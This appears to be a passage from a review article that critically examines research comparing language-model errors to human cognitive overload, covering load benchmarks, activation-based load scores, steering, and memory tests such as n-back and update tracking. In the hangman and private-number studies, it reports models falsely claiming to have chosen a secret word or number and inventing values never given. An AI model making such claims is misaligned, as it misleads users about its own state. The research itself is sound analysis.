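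| From dissimilar to similar distractors | 87.8 → 79.7% | 93.8 → 97.8% | 52.3 → 21.0% |
| Also remember three words | 88.3 → 88.5% | 97.2 → 95.9% | 45.0 → 38.5% |
| Also count the word "the" | 88.3 → 82.2% | 97.2 → 94.8% | 45.0 → 40.8% |
| Also multiply 34 by 26 | 88.3 → 85.1% | 97.2 → 94.3% | 45.0 → 38.6% |
| Shuffle statements within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3% | 97.9 → 95.4% | 49.7 → 29.0% |
| Shuffle statements across problems | 89.5 → 55.1% | 97.9 → 83.7% | 49.7 → 18.5% |
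| Underspecify the target | 88.9 → 81.0% | 91.3 → 54.4% | 48.6 → 37.3% |

The amount of text often mattered less than how it was arranged or worded. In maths, shuffling statements across problems lowered scores by 34 points without adding any text, while adding 19 irrelevant problems lowered them by 2.5. In the context problems, replacing one name with "the latter" lowered scores by 37 points. The largest model, Qwen3 14B, scored highest after that change, falling from 97.5 to 74 per cent, while the others ended between 42 and 56 per cent.

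When the models had to remember three words, four of them lost between 1 and 6 points on maths and Llama gained 14.5, so the apparent lack of effect on average is misleading. Llama also gained 11.5 points when it had to multiply two numbers as well, which is the opposite of what should happen to an overloaded processor. The word task is also a poor imitation of a memory test for people, because the three words stay in the prompt and the model can copy them at the end without having remembered them. Gupta and colleagues scored only the main answer, so a model could neglect the second task without losing marks.

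### Whether the problem stayed the same

Some of these changes may have altered the problem as well as its presentation. If "Julia owns 276 tarts" comes after the statement that she handed out 44, a reader could take 276 as the number she had left and answer 285. Each statement keeps a label that shows its original place, but the model has to infer that the labels give the order of events.

The analogy problems with similar distractors have a more serious fault. The distractors use the same kind of pair as the target but follow a different rule. The published template includes an instruction to ignore the labels' numbers when inferring the rule, and doesn't appear to mark which examples belong with the question. The prompt lists only three possible rules, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The models were right only 21 per cent of the time, probably because they followed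 the rules of the more numerous distractors, which was reasonable given the prompt.

Underspecification and shuffling also add steps to the reasoning, since the model must work out what "the latter" refers to or reorder the statements. Gupta and colleagues count this as extraneous load because the wording causes it. But the theory defines intrinsic load by how many elements a person must consider together, and these changes increase that number, so the design doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of load.

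The benchmark shows that accuracy falls under certain conditions, but it doesn't measure a capacity. The fall could have many causes, such as confusion between similar names or too little practice with disordered text. If a limited capacity were the cause, extra load should do the most harm when the problem is already hard. Gupta and colleagues wrote easy and difficult versions of the maths and analogy problems, but they didn't combine them with the five changes. They also left for future work how different kinds of load add up, and they didn't test people for comparison.

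CogLoadBench also doesn't distinguish hallucination from other errors. Every prompt asks for a brief explanation and an answer, and none offers "I don't know" as a reply. A subtraction error, an answer copied from another problem and an invented number all get the same score. The results support the idea that presentation affects accuracy, but they can't show whether a higher load makes fabrication more common or whether the models would have abstained if given the option.

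### The Extraneous Load Score

Gupta and colleagues also tried to measure load inside the model before it answers. Their Extraneous Load Score, or ELS, uses 30 features of the model's activity as it processes the prompt. These describe how strong the activity is, how concentrated it is, how much it changes from layer to layer and how similar the representations of the context and the question are. For each model, a small neural network f learns to turn the features φ(x) of a prompt x into a score between 0 and 1:

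ELS(x) = σ(f(φ(x)))

Here σ maps any number into that range. The network trains on pairs of prompts that contain the same problem, one with low load and one with high load.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the score on new problems. The figures below are AUROCs for distinguishing high-load from low-load prompts, so 0.5 is chance. For the last column, they trained the network on the four features other than the one in that row.

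| Feature varied | Prompt length alone | ELS | ELS, feature left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distractors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of distractors | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Second task | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Order of statements | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Underspecification | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

The high values in the ELS column come from comparing prompts with different text. A network can detect an instruction to count the word "the" without measuring the strain it causes. The last column is more informative. If all five changes used up the same limited capacity, a score trained on four of them should detect the fifth, but for three of the five it was close to chance. Gupta and colleagues accept that no single direction in the model's activity corresponds to extraneous load. Adding just four pairs of prompts with the missing feature raised the average from 0.65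 to 0.85, so the score can be adapted to a new change with few examples.

The score also predicts poorly how much a change harms accuracy. It detects extra distractors perfectly, although adding up to 19 of them barely affected accuracy in maths, and it is worst at detecting underspecification, which caused the largest loss in the context problems. Gupta and colleagues therefore fitted another version to the accuracy losses. Given two conditions, this version correctly identified the more harmful one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the original. But every condition appeared in both the fitting and the test data, so it could succeed by recognizing the condition. It also defines high load by the models' failures, which reintroduces the circularity that critics find in the human theory.

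A further test checked whether ELS responds to difficulty. Harder maths problems lowered accuracy by 17 points and harder analogies by 57, but ELS moved by only about 6 per cent of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts, up for maths and down for analogies. This is good evidence that ELS doesn't simply detect hard questions. It also means ELS cannot show how close a model is to a limit. In the theory, both kinds of load use the same capacity, so a measure of how much is in use should also rise with difficulty.

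### Steering and real documents

To see whether similar effects occur with real documents, Gupta and colleagues gave models questions about legal contracts (the CUAD dataset) and scientific papers (QASPER). They scored each answer by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that match the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that the answer includes:

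F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models scored an average of 74.4 when given a single passage from a contract and 47.5 when the prompt also included 49 random passages from other contracts. On scientific papers, the average fell from 45.7 to 23.7 when six irrelevant papers were added. Some of the drop on contracts may have occurred because a random passage contained another contract's clause of the same type. The paper describes excluding such clauses only in the test with similar passages. QASPER, the scientific-paper dataset, includes questions that its papers don't answer. Scores on those questions could have shown whether extra text leads models to invent answers, but the published results don't separate them.

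If the activity that ELS detects causes the errors, reducing it should restore accuracy. Gupta and colleagues tested this by steering the models as they processed the documents. They found a direction w along which the fitted score rises, then shrank the part of the hidden state h that lies along it:

h_new = h + α(h · w)w, with α below zero

With α = −0.3, for instance, this removes 30 per cent of that part before the program restores h to its original length.

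Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and type of load, steering raised F1 by an average of 0.42 points, while steering in a random direction lowered it by 0.03. If the 12 results are independent, the average gain is about three standard errors above zero, so it is probably not due to chance. But the gain was more than twice its own standard error in only one combination. Adding 49 passages had lowered the two Qwen3 models' scores on contracts by 29 and 26 points, and steering recovered 0.4 and 0.9 points, about 1 to 3 per cent of the loss. Either this direction has little to do with the errors or steering is a crude way to change it.

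### A capacity that nobody measured

Adapala's paper comes closest to stating the overload account as a formula. It defines "context saturation" as the point where

L_int + L_ext > W

Intrinsic load, L_int, is the number of relevant tokens in the prompt, L_ext is the number of irrelevant ones, and W is the model's working-memory capacity. Performance should drop sharply once L_int + L_ext exceeds W. But the paper never estimates W for any model, so the formula can't predict where the drop will occur. Counting tokens also makes intrinsic load a measure of length, so a long list of simple facts has a higher intrinsic load than a short, difficult puzzle.

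The experiment used 200 questions, drawn from company filings and two existing question sets, that were meant to require several facts. Adapala mixed the relevant passages with irrelevant ones, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the prompt was irrelevant. Three of the five models, including Llama 3 70B, scored zero even without irrelevant text, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of load. GPT-4o often left out its final answer. That leaves Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy fell steadily from 85 per cent on clean prompts to 82, 78 and 72 per cent as the share of irrelevant text rose, whereas the formula predicts a sharp drop.

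Adapala argues that length alone can't explain the decline, because Gemini still scored 82 per cent when the extra text was neutral filler. But the filler came from unrelated books and the distracting passages from unrelated documents, so both were irrelevant. The difference in scores may depend on what the distracting passages were about, or on how they separated the relevant ones.

The statistics are also unreliable. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 0.003 for each percentage point of irrelevant text, which would be a fall of 24 points at 80 per cent, but its own figures show a fall of 13. Each item was run ten times at a temperature of zero, which should give nearly the same answer every time. FanOutQA, one of the question sets, appears in the reference list under two different groups of authors and two different conferences.

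According to the abstract, the results support the theory that hallucination is guessing under uncertainty. The conclusion withdraws this claim and states that the experiment did not measure confident fabrication and that only the Gemini result can be interpreted. The only remaining finding is that one older model became less accurate as the amount of irrelevant text increased. Other researchers have shown this effect more convincingly.

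Zhang uses the theory's vocabulary to make models write fewer tokens. A prompt asks the model to rate a question's complexity from 1 to 10 and set itself a budget, perhaps 50 tokens for an easy question and 500 for a hard one. Zhang, who works for a technology company, reports savings of up to 45 per cent without loss of accuracy. Even if that result holds up, the budget is a rule the developer added, so it can't show that the model already had a limit.

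### Known failures, renamed as overload

In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) interpret several known failures of language models as cognitive overload. Models asked to review their own work often keep a wrong answer, and Shang and colleagues suggest that holding the problem, the draft and the criticism at once is too much for the model. Adding more worked examples to a prompt can also reduce accuracy on hard problems, which they compare to the harm that redundant information does to people. They attribute the narrower range of answers after training on human preferences to a "conformance load".

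These are new labels for known declines, since in each case the evidence of overload is the failure itself. There are also simpler explanations. A model may keep a wrong answer because it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, as in the snowballing experiments. Preference training makes highly rated answers more likely, so answers should become less varied even when the prompt demands very little. Shang and colleagues call the comparison a functional analogy and do not claim that the theory describes how models work.

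They also looked for measurable signs of load in one small model, Mistral 7B. One was attention entropy, which applies the semantic entropy formula to each token's share of the attention. It rose from 4.4 on the easiest arithmetic problems to 6.1 on the hardest, equivalent to going from attention spread evenly over about 85 tokens to about 450. Longer prompts alone raise attention entropy, so the comparison depends on prompts being equally long across difficulty levels. The paper describes matching prompt length across levels in one place and within each level in another. It also doesn't report whether the model made more errors when entropy was high, or identify an entropy value at which the model fails.

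The other sign was perplexity, which measures how surprising the correct answer is to the model. A perplexity of 3 is like choosing among three equally likely tokens. On hard questions, perplexity fell from 120.5 to 85.4 as the instructions became more detailed, then rose to 100.7 with the longest ones. On easy questions, it rose slightly, from 3.37 to 3.46. Shang and colleagues interpret the fall as relief from load and the rises as extra load. An explanation that fits a change in either direction is hard to refute unless it predicts where the direction will change.

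One prediction that could have failed is that, if a single model is overloaded, sharing the work among several should help on demanding tasks and hurt on simple ones, where coordination is wasted effort. In the CoThinker system, six copies of a model work in parallel, exchange a limited number of messages and keep a shared summary. Averaged over three Gemini 1.5 models, CoThinker scored 5.3 points higher than a single answer on maths and 3.8 higher on reasoning, but 5.8 lower on following instructions. This fits the prediction, but on the smallest model CoThinker wrote about 19 times as many tokens, and extra attempts can improve answers whether or not the model was overloaded. A fairer comparison is with systems in which several copies of a model debate the answer. After correction for the number of tests, CoThinker was not significantly better than the stronger of two such systems on any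 type of task, and it was significantly worse at following instructions.

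## How model failures differ from human overload

The overload account compares a language model to a person who has too much to think about. Researchers can check this comparison by giving people and models the same memory tests. Models remember far more than people on these tests but are often worse at ignoring or replacing information.

### Two kinds of memory

Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that a person can hold about four chunks in working memory, where a chunk can be a single digit or a familiar phrase. People near that limit usually slow down, often notice the strain, and tire if the work goes on.

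A standard language model keeps every token of the prompt available, up to the limit of its context window. It uses roughly the same computation for each token it writes, because every token passes through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. It doesn't tire over successive queries, since its parameters stay the same and each new conversation starts fresh.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model perfectly repeated lists of up to 20 digits. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) compared six older open models with published human results on a wider range of tasks.

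| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat digits in order | about 7 digits | at least 50 digits |
| Repeat digits in reverse | about 5 digits | smaller models decline after 15–20 |
| Respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore conflicting letters around it | 93–96% correct | about 40–60% correct |
| Sort cards by a rule that changes without warning | 70–80% correct | 27–44% correct |

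The models failed on strings such as BBCBB, but if a small memory store were filling up, they should have failed on the long lists of digits first. The letter task may be an unfair test, because models receive tokens instead of separate letters, and de Langis and colleagues accept that the models may have had trouble with the idea of a centre. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, to match the time pressure on people.

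In the card task, all six models became less accurate over a 102-turn conversation. This looks like fatigue, but the earlier turns were still in the prompt and may have interfered with the later ones. Starting a new conversation would remove the earlier turns at once, whereas a tired person needs rest.

Some systems are closer to people than standard models are. Reasoning models can write more before answering a hard question, so they can spend more computation on it. Other systems summarize or drop old parts of a conversation. Wang and colleagues built an extreme version that made a model store what it read in four short entries and then answer from those entries alone. This brought digit spans much closer to human ones, while telling the models to imitate people with limited memory had little effect on most of them.

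The models' errors still differed from people's. After one wrong digit, models with the four-entry store also got the next one wrong 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for people. The models often gave the beginning of a list and left out the rest. An assistant that summarizes old messages could lose details in a similar way, and might then invent them if a user asks about them.

### Matching letters in a sequence

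In the n-back task, people see letters one at a time and decide whether each matches the one n places earlier. They do worse as n increases. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) found a similar decline in ChatGPT, and researchers then debated whether it showed a human-like limit. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2025), argued that poor scores come at least partly from failing to understand the task or keep to it. For example, a model may score poorly because it drifts into comparing neighbouring letters, not because it has run out of memory.

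Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, checked for this in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models received 24 letters, with the correct answers to all the earlier ones. Gong measured performance with a standard score:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent scores about 2, and one that guesses scores 0.

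The median score fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.91 at n = 4 and 0.52 at n = 6. A different value of n fit the answers better in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and n, all involving small models at n = 4 or above. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the decline in this experiment. As in people, errors were concentrated on lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. At n = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for 79 per cent of the lures one place away from the right position, but for only 4 per cent of other non-matches.

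Gong and Zhang had earlier suggested, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, that models fail because they can't focus their attention sharply enough on the letter they need. Gong's new results count against that explanation. When a model missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most for the task were focused on the right letter in 84 to 93 per cent of cases. Sharpening their attention raised the score by a median of only 0.05.

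Weakening the information about the identity of every letter except the right one raised the score by 0.60. With this change, Qwen2.5 14B did better at n = 3 than it normally did at n = 2. The right letter was evidently available, but the other letters interfered with the decision. This isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing the right letter in advance.

The lure errors are harder to interpret. In more than 90 per cent of them, the heads attended more to a neighbouring letter than to the right one. Gong argues that the heads attend to a matching letter wherever it is, and that the model also records the letter's position. At n = 2, a classifier reading the model's internal activity could identify 95 per cent of these errors as lures. This shows that the information needed to identify them was present, but not that the model's later layers could use it.

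The comparison with people works fairly well here, since some psychologists also explain lure errors by competition between items still in memory. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. However, the limit is not built into the transformer design, since small two-layer transformers that Gong trained only on this task performed equally well from n = 1 to n = 6. Wang and colleagues also found near-perfect accuracy up to n = 3 in their models, some of which were much newer and larger than Gong's. But accuracy is more forgiving than d′, because a model can score well on it by usually answering "no match".

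### Values that have been replaced

Interference also occurs when new information replaces old information. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested models on a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Braque" followed later by "visual art: Pollock". The models had to give the latest value for each category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. At 400 updates, the largest models were still fairly accurate, while most mid-sized ones had fallen to zero accuracy.

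Longer prompts can't explain all of this. In a control experiment, Wang and Sun kept the number of updates the same but changed how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories but less than 5 per cent accurate when asked about 46. More categories also require a longer answer, so some errors may have arisen while the model was writing it.

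When the updates came in a fixed order instead of a shuffled one, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, then dropped to near zero. A capacity limit should produce this kind of sharp failure, which Adapala's experiment did not find. Larger models handled more updates before accuracy dropped. But accuracy declined gradually when the same kind of material was shuffled, so the number of updates alone can't predict when a model will fail.

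When the models answered wrongly after few updates, they usually gave a slightly older value for the right category, but as the number of updates grew, they increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the prompt. This supports the weaker version of the overload account, since more interference led to more invention. However, the prompt told the models to end with a value for every category and did not offer "I don't know" as a reply, so the experiment can't show how many invented values would have been prevented by letting the models abstain.

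Old information also interferes with people's recall, but Wang and Sun cite earlier studies in which human accuracy levelled off as outdated items accumulated. People still might not beat the models on the full task, because someone who can hold about four chunks in working memory would presumably struggle to track 46 changing values without notes.

In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found that all 39 models they tested retained early information better than recent information, the opposite of the usual human pattern. But Xiong and colleagues found errors biased towards recent letters in the n-back task, so the direction of the interference probably depends on the task.

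### Remembering something that was never written down

All these tests leave the information in the prompt. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, object that such tests measure how well a model searches text, whereas a person doing the n-back task can't look back at earlier items. So they tested 17 models on tasks that depend on something the model has supposedly chosen in private.

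In the simplest task, the researchers asked each model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and included in the prompt a ready-made reply saying it had done so. They then asked, in separate conversations, whether the number was 1, 2, and so on up to 10, repeating each question 200 times. If a model had settled on a number and answered honestly, the shares of "Yes" answers for the ten numbers would add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to 0.05 or less, because these models nearly always answered "No".

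A total near 1 doesn't prove that the model privately chose a number either. One version of GPT-4o totaled 1.09 for numbers from 1 to 10, but 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. A model that answered "Yes" at random a tenth of the time would also appear to pass the ten-number test.

In another task, GPT-4o had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing that object with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials. Huang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o not keeping an object in memory, but when they named the object in every question, it still contradicted itself in 158 trials. Most of the failures must therefore have another cause, such as misjudging sizes and weights.

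The third task was a number trick in which the model had to choose four numbers and rearrange them in its "head", following instructions that always leave two identical numbers. Without written reasoning, no model succeeded more than 26 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded every time, although o4-mini succeeded only 36 per cent of the time. Once the numbers are in the text, the model no longer has to hold them internally.

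*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) applies the same idea to a word game in which the model has to choose a secret word. In one published log, a memory tool saved the user's guesses and the instruction to choose a word, but no secret word. A model can therefore falsely claim to have a word in mind even when it has almost nothing to remember. Many of these models found keeping one number or word in mind harder than memorizing 50 digits, which is the opposite of what people find.

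### The student, the patient and the bullshitter

Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. The comparison predicts that errors will depend on which facts the model has learned and how the test scores wrong answers. This fits the SimpleQA experiment, in which GPT-5-mini gave far more wrong answers when told to guess. But a student usually knows which answers are guesses, whereas models often failed to abstain even when the prompt stated a heavy penalty for errors. The comparison also fits poorly when a model has learned the relevant facts but answers from a familiar association instead.

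*Hallucination or Confabulation? Neuroanatomy as metaphor in Large Language Models* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) compares language models to patients who confabulate, often after brain damage. These patients fill gaps in memory with false details and believe them. "Confabulation" is arguably the better term, because a hallucination in medicine is a perception of something that isn't there, and a language model has no senses. If the comparison holds, models should give detailed, sincere-sounding answers where they lack information, even when the question is easy to understand, as with the invented fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

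In the theory by Kalai and colleagues, a pretrained model produces false statements because it matches its training text well, whereas the medical comparison suggests that something has broken. Features for familiar and unfamiliar names also often help models abstain, although the comparison implies that models can't detect when they lack information. Changing the instructions can greatly reduce a model's false answers without changing the network.

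Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), because each term implies that false answers come from a fault in a process that normally aims at truth. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Bullshit is "soft" if the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth and "hard" if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

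Hicks and colleagues' view that language models are indifferent to truth fits how the models generate text, since they compute the next token in the same way whether the sentence turns out to be true or false. The view also doesn't require a separate cause for every false sentence. But it doesn't explain why a model is right about some facts and wrong about others. Complete indifference is also hard to reconcile with training that rewards correct answers, and with signals inside some models that partly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a program can respond to such signals without caring about truth. That may be so, but the signals still affect how often the program states falsehoods, which is what users need to know.

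### What the overload comparison is useful for

Comparing models to overloaded people has led to good experiments, which is the best argument for the comparison. Gong used the n-back task, which comes from psychology, to separate two explanations that are hard to distinguish in people. This was possible because researchers can observe a model's internal activity on every trial. CogLoadBench used cognitive load theory to bring together five prompt features that earlier studies had mostly tested separately. Shang and colleagues call the theory a "design lens" when they use it this way.

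The comparison also suggests some practical advice that the experiments support:

- Ask for a few values at a time when a document contains many similar ones.
- Put the steps of a problem in order, and repeat a name if "the latter" could be hard to follow.
- Remove outdated versions of a fact instead of asking the model to ignore them.

Models seem to differ most from people in how poorly they disregard information when told to, which people can do deliberately. When Wang and Sun inserted instructions to forget earlier updates, accuracy improved by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates per category, and the errors clustered among the updates just before the instruction. Inserting a made-up exchange that treated the earlier updates as a finished task worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

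Some advice for people doesn't carry over to models. A rest between questions, for example, wouldn't help a model. Cognitive load theory also warns that redundant information can interfere with learning, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that repeating a problem at the end of a long prompt helped models solve it.
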